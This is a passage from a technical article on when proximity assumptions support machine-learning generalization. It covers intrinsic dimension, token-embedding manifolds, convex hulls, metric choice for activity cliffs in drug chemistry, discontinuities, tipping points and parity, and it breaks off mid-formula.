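Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbours. One common method divides each example's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the data are locally uniform, the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The median is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. High dimensions are hard to tell apart because their ratios are all close to 1.

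In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) used five variants of neighbour-based estimation to estimate the intrinsic dimension of six classes of images. The estimates ranged from 12 to 20 for two handwritten digits from MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, from 16 to 34 for birds and cats from CIFAR-10, and from 21 to 59 for koalas and butterflies from ImageNet. Earlier neighbour-based estimates by Pope and colleagues were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

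A newer method that uses diffusion models gives much higher estimates. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites values of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the earlier neighbour-based figures as severe underestimates. Image preparation also affects the estimates. When Huang and colleagues normalized the contrast of the koala photographs, one of their estimates rose from 25 to 72.

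In tests on surfaces of known dimension, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that most methods underestimated the dimension when it was high. Noise pushed the estimates up, and larger samples did not correct this. Real images may have both a high true dimension and noise, so estimates for them could be too high or too low.

By the averaging formula, matching the accuracy that 100 examples give in one dimension takes about 25,000 examples in dimension 7 and about 10^62 in dimension 152. So the manifold hypothesis can explain, through these rates, why models succeed with tens of thousands of images only if the low estimates of dimension are roughly right. Otherwise something else must make the task easier, such as wide gaps between the classes.

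### Token embeddings

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each one by a list of numbers called its embedding. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether the embeddings in four openly available models lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lay within distance r. Near a point on a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows like r^d, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. A statistically significant change of slope at short distances is evidence against a manifold.

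The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma7B's 32,016, 40 of Mistral7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia6.9B's 50,254. That is only about one token in a thousand, but failure to reject at the others does not show that they lie on a manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, yet the estimated dimensions varied widely within most of the models. At short distances in Mistral7B, a quarter of the tokens had a local dimension of 9 or less and another quarter had 220 or more.

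The test assumes a limit on how sharply the manifold bends, and Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Some of the rejections could therefore come from a manifold that bends more sharply than the limit allows. Either way, a single low dimension does not describe these embeddings well.

Covering arguments do not strictly need a manifold. A flat sheet with a curve attached is not a manifold where the two meet, but it is as easy to cover as the sheet alone. The result also concerns only the first layer of a language model. Nearly every token occurs in training, so the novelty in use comes from the sequence of tokens. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can carry through to a model's output under certain conditions. They expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work.

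### The convex hull in many dimensions

In 2021, Balestriero and colleagues started a debate by concluding that models almost always extrapolate, because high-dimensional inputs rarely fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A new input lies inside the hull only if, in every direction, at least one training example lies at least as far out as the input. A single feature such as softness gives only two directions to check, but a hundred features give far more, so a new input is more likely to fall outside the hull.

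Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region also lies near its boundary. The outer 5 percent of the radius contains about 10 percent of a disc's area, but 99.4 percent of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concluded from this that generalization requires leaving the hull when the intrinsic dimension is high.

An older theorem about points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball concerns the chance that none of them lies inside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues cite this theorem but misstate it as a result about new inputs. They say that, as d grows, a new input almost certainly falls inside the hull of the training examples if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and outside if there are fewer. That threshold is about 10^13 at d = 100. As a training set grows, at least one example is likely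 to lie inside the hull of the others long before most new inputs fall inside the hull.

*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves roughly how many training examples are needed before a new input is likely to fall inside their convex hull. For inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, the threshold is about d^((d+1)/2) examples, or roughly 10^101 at d = 100. For inputs with independent, normally distributed coordinates, it is about e^(d/2), or roughly 5 × 10^21 at d = 100. These corrected thresholds strengthen the conclusion that new inputs rarely fall inside the hull.

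The threshold depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the examples are random corners of a cube and the new inputs are spread evenly through it, the threshold is about (2/√e)^d, according to an earlier result that Bonnet and colleagues cite. That is only about 2.4 × 10^8 at d = 100, but it still grows exponentially with d. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that the threshold must grow at least exponentially for a broad class of distributions.

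Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They converted each image into 512 numbers, using either a random linear projection or a neural network trained on ImageNet, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Random projection, 10 numbers | 20 | 30 | Trained network, 10 numbers | 20 | 30 |
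|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 | 12 | 0 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | 89 | 41 | 15 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 | 48 | 22 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Discarding numbers keeps every input that is already inside the hull there and may bring others in. The percentages of inputs inside the hull therefore can't be higher with all 512 numbers than with any selection of 30.

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside the convex hull of its training set in pixel space. CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull in a trained network's 64-number internal representation. The most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training images. But moving a test image to the hull visibly changed the object in it, so the distance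 was more than slight noise.

### Why a low manifold dimension does not help with the hull

New turntable photographs can fall outside the hull of the examples even though the photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Suppose for simplicity that the curve they form is a circle of radius 1, with examples one degree apart. The hull is then a polygon with 360 sides. A new photograph halfway between two neighbouring examples is less than 0.009 from each, but it lies on the arc just outside the polygon. Adding examples brings the polygon closer to the circle, but new points on the circle still lie outside unless they coincide with an example. The circle's centre is inside the hull, but it is 1 unit from every example and no angle of the turntable produces it.

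The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A circle fits in a flat space of 2 dimensions, but a curve that bends in many directions can need hundreds. Balestriero and colleagues tested a one-dimensional path that turned through more and more dimensions, and found that the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the flat space. When they instead placed the data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

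### Interpolation along the manifold

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that deep learning interpolates. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes his argument as being about interpolation on the manifold. A network learns to unfold this curved surface, and can then predict by moving between nearby examples on it. In the turntable case, the new photograph is outside the hull in pixel space but between its neighbours in angle.

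*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested this idea on networks trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The last layer before the output had 128 units. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduced their activities to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. With 8 numbers, and in some cases with 4, the networks classified images about as accurately from the reconstructed activities as from the originals. In the compressed spaces of up to 8 dimensions, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

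The hull result is weaker support than it appears, because tens of thousands of examples usually enclose most new ones in so few dimensions. Even with the random projections in the table above, more than 80 percent of test images fall inside the hull at 10 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also warn that compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. They used eight standard techniques to map the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies inside the hull of the others, but the resulting pictures no longer showed this.

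It is more informative that so few numbers preserve the classification. This finding concerns the activations of a network that has already discarded much of the information that doesn't help separate ten classes, so it doesn't show that the images themselves have only 4 or 8 dimensions. The circle shows that data on a low-dimensional manifold can lie outside the hull. Chollet's view is therefore compatible with Yousefzadeh's finding that test images remain outside the hull even in the 64-number representation, although Yousefzadeh sees this as a reason to doubt that the network interpolates on a low-dimensional manifold.

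Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and they are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues establish that models can predict accurately for inputs outside the hull, since almost all test images lie outside it and good classifiers get most of them right. They do not show that these models can predict accurately far from their training examples. Chollet's account explains why a point outside the hull may still be easy to predict, but lying between examples on the manifold does not guarantee an accurate prediction if those examples are far apart.

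### Hull membership and reliability

Bonnasse-Gahot tested whether hull membership or distance from the training set better predicted errors. In the 16-number space, about half the test images were inside the hull, so both groups were large enough to study. The networks were more likely to label an image correctly if it was closer to the training set, whether it was inside or outside the hull. Once distance was taken into account, hull membership had no consistent effect across datasets and networks. The relation with distance held for most combinations, but with some distance measures it failed for the simplest and least accurate networks on CIFAR-10.

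With one or two inputs, being outside the convex hull of the training data is a useful warning. For example, a mango softer than any the shopper has tasted has examples on only one side. With hundreds of inputs, almost every new case is outside the hull, so being outside does not distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Being inside does not by itself make a prediction reliable, because the centre of a circle of training examples is inside the hull but far from every example.

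Distance to the nearest examples is a better guide, as long as it reflects differences that affect the output. Yousefzadeh notes that changing the background of a cat photograph can move it far in pixel space, even though it still shows the same cat.

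## Which measure of distance should decide what counts as near?

The Lipschitz band, the covering number and the nearest neighbour all depend on the metric. A function can be smooth under one metric and rough under another.

For example, 23:00 and 01:00 are 22 hours apart along a line from 0 to 24, but 2 hours apart around a 24-hour clock face. Suppose an electricity meter resets at midnight and then rises by 1 unit per hour, so that it shows 23 at 23:00 and 1 at 01:00. Along the line, the reading has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Around the circle, it changes by 22 units in 2 hours, and between 23:59 and 00:01 it changes at a rate of 719 units per hour. This rate grows without limit as the two times approach midnight from opposite sides, so the reading has no Lipschitz constant under the circular metric.

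The circle suits the average temperature at each hour better, because temperature changes continuously through midnight. Suppose it never changes by more than 1 degree per hour, and we have measurements from 23:30 and 06:00 and want to estimate it at 00:30. Along the line, the nearest measurement is the one from 06:00, 5.5 hours away, so using it as the estimate guarantees an error of at most 5.5 degrees. Around the circle, the 23:30 measurement is only 1 hour away, which reduces the maximum error to 1 degree. The line gives a looser guarantee because it places 23:30 and 00:30 23 hours apart, even though the temperature is no steeper along it.

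How an input is represented often determines the metric. If the hour h is a single number, subtraction gives a distance of 22 hours between 23:00 and 01:00. If it is a point on a circle with coordinates cos(2πh/24) and sin(2πh/24), those times are 0.52 apart, while noon and midnight are 2 apart. By contrast, changing the unit from hours to minutes makes every distance 60 times larger and the Lipschitz constant 60 times smaller, so the error bound stays the same.

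### Activity cliffs

Molecules have no equally obvious metric. Drug chemists measure how strongly candidate molecules act on a target protein, often using Ki, which is lower for molecules that bind more tightly. Its negative logarithm, pKi, rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in potency. Chemists generally expect similar molecules to have similar potency, and an activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules that breaks this expectation. *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* (Abe, Miyao and Bajorath, 2026) cites earlier surveys in which about 20 percent of compounds were part of at least one cliff.

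A typical definition of an activity cliff requires two molecules to differ by more than 1 unit of pKi and to be closer than some threshold distance. The structure-activity landscape index, which Guha and Van Drie introduced in 2008, divides the difference in potency by the distance. For a pair that differs by 1.16 units, the index is 11.6 if the distance is 0.1 and 2.9 if the distance is 0.4.

In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) point out that this index is an empirical Lipschitz constant, so any valid Lipschitz constant for potency must be at least as large as the highest index among the measured pairs. They also treat a high index as equivalent to being a cliff, which is not quite right. With s = 0.1, every cliff has an index above 10, but so does a pair that isn't a cliff because it differs by only half a unit, at a distance of 0.01.

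### One set of molecules, fifteen distances

The standard way to compare molecules is by their fingerprints, which are lists of ones and zeros that record which patterns of atoms each molecule contains. Tanimoto similarity is the number of patterns two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. Dice similarity is twice the shared number divided by the sum of the two molecules' totals. Subtracting either similarity from 1 gives a distance.

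Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues tested three kinds of fingerprint (Morgan, MACCS and RDKit) with both similarities. They also tested three neural networks that convert molecules into lists of numbers (MolFormer, ChemBERTa and CheMeleon) with three distances: straight-line distance, the sum of absolute differences, and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists. They applied each of the fifteen combinations to 1,924 compounds tested against the main protease of SARS-CoV-2, 3,574 against the clotting protein Factor Xa, and 6,280 against the dopamine D2 receptor.

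With a 90 percent similarity cutoff on the SARS-CoV-2 data, Morgan fingerprints with Tanimoto similarity gave 142 cliff pairs, CheMeleon with cosine distance gave 752, and RDKit fingerprints with Dice similarity gave 7,903. The molecules and potencies were identical, so the 55-fold range comes entirely from the representation and metric.

But that range does not mean that potency is 55 times rougher under one distance than another, because a 90 percent similarity cutoff is stricter on some scales than on others. A Dice similarity of 0.90 corresponds to a Tanimoto similarity of only 0.82 for the same fingerprints. Dice and Tanimoto rank all pairs in the same order, but a fixed cutoff admits more pairs under Dice, and therefore usually more cliffs.

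Comparing the same share of the most similar pairs avoids this problem. If closeness were uninformative, the most similar 1 percent of pairs would contain about 1 percent of the pairs that differ more than tenfold in potency. The figure is about 0.46 percent for SARS-CoV-2 and 0.88 percent for dopamine D2 on the curve that Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues fitted for Morgan fingerprints with Tanimoto similarity. These were the best results of the fifteen combinations on each target, so even the best distance was only modestly informative. For dopamine D2, most of the benefit came from roughly the closest 0.1 percent of pairs.

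ChemBERTa did no better than an uninformative distance on any target. It placed nearly all molecules about equally far apart, so a molecule's nearest neighbours were hardly closer to it than other molecules were. Under cosine distance, the molecules involved in cliffs also fell into a single region of its space. Classifiers that used the differences between two molecules' ChemBERTa representations to identify cliff pairs performed at about chance level.

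### Why mirror-image molecules can have distance zero

Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms joined by the same bonds but arranged differently in space. Mirror-image molecules are one kind. A protein's binding site differs from its own mirror image, so one of two mirror-image molecules may fit it much better than the other. The fingerprints in the study record only which atoms are bonded to which. All six fingerprint combinations therefore gave every pair of stereoisomers a distance of zero, and changing from Tanimoto to Dice could not distinguish them.

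Three-dimensional coordinates do not automatically solve the problem. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) describes a common requirement that a network's output stay the same when a molecule's coordinates are rotated, shifted or reflected. Ignoring rotations and shifts is sensible because they leave the molecule the same. But a network that also ignores reflections gives mirror-image molecules the same representation.

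All the learned representations that Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues tested gave stereoisomers non-zero distances, and MolFormer with cosine distance was the most consistent across the targets. The ranking changed for matched molecular pairs, which differ by one chemical change at one site. For these pairs, the researchers measured the spread of distances between cliff partners relative to the average distance. This relative spread was 0.73 to 0.99 on the three targets for MACCS fingerprints with Dice similarity, while the lowest values, around 0.3, came from ChemBERTa and from MolFormer without cosine distance. A wide spread is only a rough sign of sensitivity, since distances can vary for reasons unrelated to potency. Still, no combination of representation and distance measure did well on both kinds of pair.

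### What a good representation has to do

A representation should not merge inputs whose outputs differ, and it should not separate inputs whose outputs agree. For a target function f and a distance d between representations, a two-sided Lipschitz condition expresses both demands:

a·|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ d(x, z) ≤ b·|f(x) − f(z)|

Here a and b are positive constants, the same for every pair of inputs. The left side means that f is Lipschitz under d, with L = 1/a. The right side means that inputs with similar outputs must be close together.

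The left side fails when a representation merges inputs with different outputs. Kumar and Kargaran (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction*, give an example in which each input is a pair of numbers and the representation keeps only their absolute values, so (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both become (1, 1). If their true outputs are 1 and −1 and the two inputs are equally common, any prediction c has a mean squared error of 1 + c², which no amount of data or training can bring below 1.

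Inputs that are close but not merged cause a milder version of the problem. A model with Lipschitz constant κ can change its prediction by at most κd between two inputs a distance d apart. If their true outputs differ by Δ, the sizes of the model's two errors must add up to at least Δ − κd. For instance, if two molecules are 0.1 apart and differ by 1.5 units of potency, a model with κ = 5 must be off by at least 0.5 units on one of them. A model with a large enough κ could fit both, but its predictions could also change faster around other molecules.

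The right side fails when inputs with the same output are far apart, like the cat photographs that differ only in background. An extreme case is a metric that puts every molecule at distance 1 from every other. If pKi ranges from 5 to 9, potency is then Lipschitz with L = 4, whatever the biology, and no pair forms a cliff. But every new molecule is also at distance 1 from all the examples, so the error is only guaranteed to be at most 4 units, the width of the whole range, and the apparent smoothness doesn't make potency any easier to predict.

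If both sides held with a = b = 1, four molecules with pKi values of 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 would be enough to predict every potency between 5 and 9 to within 0.5, however many numbers described each molecule. But computing such a distance to an untested molecule would require already knowing its potency. Practical representations can only approximate the condition, and they usually have to work for several targets. Two molecules with equal potency at the dopamine receptor may differ a hundredfold in potency at Factor Xa. A representation meant for both proteins has to keep the two molecules apart, which violates the right side for the dopamine receptor.

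Sverdlov uses a different two-sided condition, which compares the distances between a network's representations of graphs with a pre-chosen distance between the graphs themselves. A network that meets the condition keeps graphs that are close under that distance close in its representations, and keeps distant graphs apart. The condition does not ensure that the chosen distance tracks differences in potency.

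### How much larger are errors near cliffs?

Most recent benchmarks use MoleculeACE, a collection of 30 datasets, each for one target protein. It labels a compound a cliff compound if another compound in the same dataset is more than 90 percent similar to it by at least one of three measures and differs at least tenfold in potency. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in units of pKi and averaged over all 30 datasets, for some of the methods in *GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026).

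| Method | Input | Cliff compounds | Other compounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Fingerprint | 0.751 | 0.629 | 1.19 |
| GraphCliff | Molecular graph | 0.757 | 0.619 | 1.22 |
| Chemprop | Molecular graph | 0.816 | 0.694 | 1.18 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Fingerprint | 0.833 | 0.728 | 1.14 |
| LSTM | Text string | 0.871 | 0.678 | 1.28 |
| MPNN | Molecular graph | 1.120 | 1.087 | 1.03 |

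The support vector machine's typical error grows from a factor of about 4.3 in potency to about 5.6. The ratio between a model's two errors can mislead on its own. The MPNN, a basic graph network, has the smallest gap only because it is inaccurate everywhere.

Other benchmarks also show larger errors, though how much larger depends on how the comparison is defined. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, divided test molecules into quarters by the severity of their cliffs. For lipophilicity, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water, the average errors of five models were 1.37 to 1.79 times as large in the most severe quarter as in the mildest. For three quantum-chemical properties, the range was 1.15 to 2.60. But the lipophilicity pairs had average Tanimoto similarities of 0.66 to 0.78, while the quantum-chemical pairs averaged only 0.04 to 0.11,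 so few of the latter would count as cliffs in the usual sense.

A harsher test shows that models rely on closeness. Abe and colleagues took series of closely related compounds, each including some that were active in a laboratory test and some that were not. They put all the active compounds from each series in the training set and the inactive ones in the test set, or the reverse. Models that used structural fingerprints mostly did worse than random guessing, because the closest training examples all had the wrong label. The design guarantees this mismatch, so the result does not show how often proximity misleads in practice. When the researchers kept each series entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, typical accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

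They also measured closeness by each compound's results in 121 other laboratory tests. In the harsher setting, typical accuracy was about 55 percent, but in a few cases it was above 70. Nearly all of these successes depended on one or a few similar tests among the 121. For one enzyme, accuracy reached 82 percent, mainly thanks to a test on a closely related enzyme. A compound's result in a related test can therefore be a better guide than its structure, but only for compounds that have already been through that test.

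### Do learned representations do better?

A neural network converts each molecule into a list of numbers before making its prediction, so training also produces a measure of distance between molecules. Many of these networks treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and each layer mixes an atom's numbers with those of its neighbours. Kim and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear version, the effect of changing one atom shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer keeps 80 percent of the difference, about 11 percent remains after ten layers.

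Kim and colleagues illustrate the result with two molecules that differ in only one small group of atoms but 31-fold in potency, with Ki values of 4.1 and 127 nanomolar. Chemprop gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.997 and, with the weaker molecule in its training set, predicted a Ki of about 19 nanomolar for the stronger one. GraphCliff, which has a separate path for local information, gave a similarity of 0.972 and predicted about 3.9 nanomolar. The general effect is weaker than in this chosen example. On another target, the rank correlation between distance and potency difference among cliff pairs was 0.21 for GraphCliff, 0.11 for fingerprints and 0.04 to 0.10 for two standard graph networks.

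Fingerprints are less prone to such merging, because changing an atom usually changes some of the recorded patterns around it. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) compared 28 pretrained models with fingerprints on 25 datasets of molecular properties in general, and all except CheMeleon were worse or practically equivalent. On cliff compounds, GraphCliff and the support vector machine with fingerprints are nearly tied, as the table shows.

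Some newer learned representations do better on cliffs. CheMeleon is a graph network trained on a million molecules to reproduce 1,613 standard chemical descriptors, such as atom counts and estimates of physical properties. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (Burns, Zalte and colleagues, 2025) reports that CheMeleon was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on the cliff compounds in all 30 MoleculeACE datasets. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, achieved this on 20. But CheMeleon combined top overall accuracy with equal errors on and off cliffs in only four datasets, and the paper also reports that it still maps similar molecules close together.

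Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *qcGEM*, trained a representation on three-dimensional structures and quantum-chemical calculations. It had the lowest average error of 33 representations on the same 30 datasets, both for all compounds and for cliff compounds alone. They fed every representation into a multilayer perceptron, which makes the comparison uniform but may put fingerprints at a disadvantage. In the results of Kim and colleagues, fingerprints had an error of 0.833 on cliff compounds with a multilayer perceptron and 0.751 with a support vector machine.

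Learned representations can thus outperform fingerprints near cliffs, and CheMeleon and qcGEM suggest that chemical knowledge in the training task helps. Forcing cliff partners apart has been less successful. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, added training penalties that push molecules with different potencies apart. Distances then tracked potency much better, but accuracy did not clearly improve, with errors of about 0.76 on cliff compounds and 0.68 overall. This is probably because separating known pairs does not teach a network which small changes will matter in a new molecule.

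### Artefacts of representation or facts of biology?

Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues argue that much of what chemists believe about cliffs reflects the chosen representation instead of the molecules. The cliff counts and the stereoisomers support this claim. But the measured 31-fold difference in potency between the two molecules above is the same under any metric, and the choice of metric affects only whether the pair counts as near. Defining distance as the difference in potency would remove every cliff, but that distance is useless for prediction. The question is therefore whether potency changes gradually under any distance that chemists can compute from structure alone.

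For the dopamine D2 receptor, none of the fifteen distances made the landscape fully smooth. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues fitted a curve to how often the index exceeds each value. The curve's shape parameter is 2 for a smooth landscape and lower when extreme values are more common. Eleven combinations reached 2 on the SARS-CoV-2 data, but the highest value on dopamine D2 was 1.91. The researchers think this reflects real biology, perhaps because the receptor switches between shapes and a small change in a molecule can shift it from one to another.

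That evidence is suggestive but limited. The dopamine data also had the lowest average index of the three targets, so they are the roughest only in the sense that extreme values are relatively common. The potencies come from many laboratories, and inconsistent measurements can look like cliffs. Such inconsistency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Factor Xa data come from the same database and reached 2 under several distances. A distance other than these fifteen might still do better.

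*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) looked for patterns in 25 million matched molecular pairs from 50 targets. A model that used only a molecule's structure identified the molecule's most cliff-prone position on its first try 53 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random choice. It also worked on unfamiliar molecular cores and across six protein families, as one would expect if cliffs follow general rules of binding. But the numbers of atoms and rings in the core predicted these positions almost as well as all eleven features together. Cuccarese's index divides the potency change by the size of the attached group, and that size tends to vary with the size of the core, so some of the model's success may come from the index itself. The model could not reliably predict which chemical change would have the largest effect, and on unfamiliar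 cores its rankings of those changes were worse than random.

Both views can be right about different cliffs. Kumar and Kargaran split the lowest error a class of models can achieve into three parts: uncertainty that remains even with the full input, information that the representation loses, and error added by limiting how steep the model may be. An apparent cliff can likewise come from a noisy measurement, from stereoisomers that a fingerprint merges, or from a protein that responds sharply to a small change. Total error does not distinguish these causes, and a poor result may also come from the particular model used. Kumar and Kargaran tested 54 combinations of prediction target and representation on bicycle rental data. In 39 of them, both fitted models missed the required accuracy, although a model within the same steepness limit could achieve it.

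The remedy depends on the cause. Repeating a measurement can reveal that an apparent cliff was a measurement error, and a representation that records handedness can separate mirror images. If potency really does change steeply with structure, chemists need examples closer to the molecule in question. Even those are not enough where potency jumps under every sensible measure of distance.

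## What goes wrong when the true relation jumps or varies quickly?

If potency really jumps at an activity cliff, extra examples help less than the earlier error bounds suggest. Suppose a target function of one input is 0 below a threshold and J above it, and a model joins neighbouring examples with straight lines. If the model gives the value v at the threshold, its error is close to v just below the threshold and close to J − v just above it. These two errors add up to at least J, so one of them is at least J/2. More examples make the line across the threshold steeper but cannot bring the larger error below J/2. The same argument holds for any continuous model, including polynomials and most neural networks.

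The average error does shrink as the examples get closer together. Suppose the examples on either side of the threshold are a distance h apart and the threshold lies halfway between them. The error then averages J/4 within that gap and is zero elsewhere, so its average over a range of length 1 is Jh/4, which halves when h does.

The density of water jumps when it boils, falling from 958 to 0.6 kilograms per cubic metre at 100 °C and sea-level pressure. Suppose someone measures the density every 10 degrees from 5 to 195 °C and joins the measurements with straight lines. The line from 95 to 105 °C gives a density of 385 at 101 °C, where the true value is 0.6. The table shows what happens when the measurements are closer together, if 100 °C always lies halfway between two of them.

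| Spacing of measurements | Average error | Share of variance explained | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 13 | 98.3% | 481 |
| 1 degree | 1.3 | 99.8% | 479 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.13 | 99.98% | 479 |

Near the boiling point, the model's predicted density can be wrong by half the density of water, even though the model is excellent by the first two measures.

The nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 avoids intermediate densities because its predictions can jump. But it always puts the jump halfway between two examples. If the liquid boiled at 103 °C instead, the predictions would be wrong by the full size of the jump everywhere between 100 and 103 °C.

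Locating the threshold takes fewer measurements than covering the whole range densely. A measurement in the middle of the gap shows which half contains the jump, and ten such steps narrow a 10-degree gap to 0.01 degrees. Evenly spaced measurements would need about 1,000 points for the same precision. With several inputs, the jump lies along a surface. *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations* (2014) locates this surface by sorting known points into regions, then choosing new points that refine the boundary. The surface may itself be smooth, so a proximity assumption can help to locate it even though the output jumps there.

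Some modellers fit a separate smooth function on each side of a jump, while others fit one across it. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) points out that fitting across the jump can be sensible for computer simulations. A jump in a simulation's output may come from numerical noise or a calculation that failed to converge, and the modeller may want to smooth it away.

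### Tipping points

Narrowing down a threshold requires examples on both sides of it. At a tipping point, a small change in conditions moves a system from one stable state to a distant one, and the records may all come from before the change. In a standard example, a state x changes at the rate r + x − x³, where r represents slowly changing outside conditions. As r rises through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, x settles at −1.00, −0.95, −0.88 and −0.79. A straight line through the last two values predicts −0.69 at r = 0.4. But the lower stable state disappears at r ≈ 0.385, and at r = 0.4 the system settles at 1.16.

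The slope of the settled state grows without limit just before the jump, as the slope of √x does near zero. So no Lipschitz constant holds all the way to the tipping point, and one estimated from the first four values would be far too small.

Other measurements can warn of a tipping point. In this example, the rate at which the system recovers from a small disturbance falls from 2 at r = 0 to 0.86 at r = 0.3, and reaches zero at the tipping point. *Tasks Makyth Models* (2023), which infers tipping points from simulations of many interacting agents, explains that recovery slows and fluctuations grow near a tipping point. Under small random shocks, the variance of x at r = 0.3 would be about 2.3 times its value at r = 0. Someone who recorded only the average state would miss this increase. The growing fluctuations do not show where the system will end up.

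### Functions that vary many times

A function can also be hard to learn because it rises and falls many times. Bengio and colleagues studied this problem for Gaussian kernel machines, a class that includes many support vector machines. Such a model adds up k bell-shaped bumps, usually centred on training examples x_i:

f(x) = b + Σ α_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the bumps, α_i sets the height of each one and may be negative, and b is a constant. Along any straight line, a model with k centres crosses zero at most 2k times, unless it is constant there. The function sin(πx) changes sign 99 times between 0 and 100, so a model needs at least 50 centres to reproduce those changes, and at least as many training examples. Extending the range to 1,000 raises the minimum to 500, although the formula for the function stays the same.

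Adding unlabelled examples does not remove the problem. Some methods link nearby inputs and spread the known labels along the links. Bengio and colleagues prove that such a method cannot produce more separate regions of constant label than it has labelled examples. A pattern of 100 alternating stripes therefore requires at least 100 labelled examples, however many unlabelled ones fill the stripes.

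### Parity on three bits

A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of ones, and odd parity otherwise. Changing any single bit changes the parity. With three bits, the eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube. Suppose the training set contains every input except 000, which has even parity.

| Distance from 000 | Training inputs | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | Odd |
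| 1.41 | 110, 101, 011 | Even |
| 1.73 | 111 | Odd |

All three nearest neighbours have the wrong label. The nearest-neighbour method predicts odd for every k from 1 to 7 except 6, where the vote is tied. Weighting all seven neighbours by inverse distance also gives odd. Leaving out a different corner of the cube at most swaps the labels, so the method fails in the same way whichever input is missing, doing worse than a coin toss even though it has the other seven answers.

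Parity satisfies a Lipschitz condition on these inputs. If odd is 1 and even is 0, the output changes by 1 over a distance of 1, so L = 1. But a point at distance 1 from a labelled neighbour could then be either 0 or 1, so the condition does not determine its label. The mistake comes from also assuming that the point most likely shares its neighbour's label.

Bengio and colleagues prove that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2^(d−1) centres to compute the parity of d bits if every centre is one of the possible inputs. That is 4 centres for three bits and 524,288 for twenty. This many is also enough, with a bump on every input that has an even number of ones and a negative constant added. If the centres can lie anywhere, d + 1 are enough. They can be placed along the diagonal from all zeros to all ones, where the height of each bump at a given input depends only on how many ones the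 input contains. The exponential growth therefore comes from restricting the centres to possible inputs.

The difficulty with parity may also arise with continuous measurements, which would make it more than an artificial puzzle. Bengio and colleagues note that parity extends to a smooth function of the sum of the inputs, such as cos(π·sum). Their theorem covers only the corners of the cube, and they argue for the continuous case but don't prove it.

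### Learning by short rules

Bengio and colleagues argue that it is possible to learn a function with many variations without detailed knowledge of the problem, because such a function can have a short description. A learner biased toward short computer programs could find sin(x) or parity from few examples, since the length of the program does not grow with the number of variations.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, state the standard guarantee for this approach. If a program of L symbols from an alphabet of size A fits m random examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases is at most

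[L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)] / m

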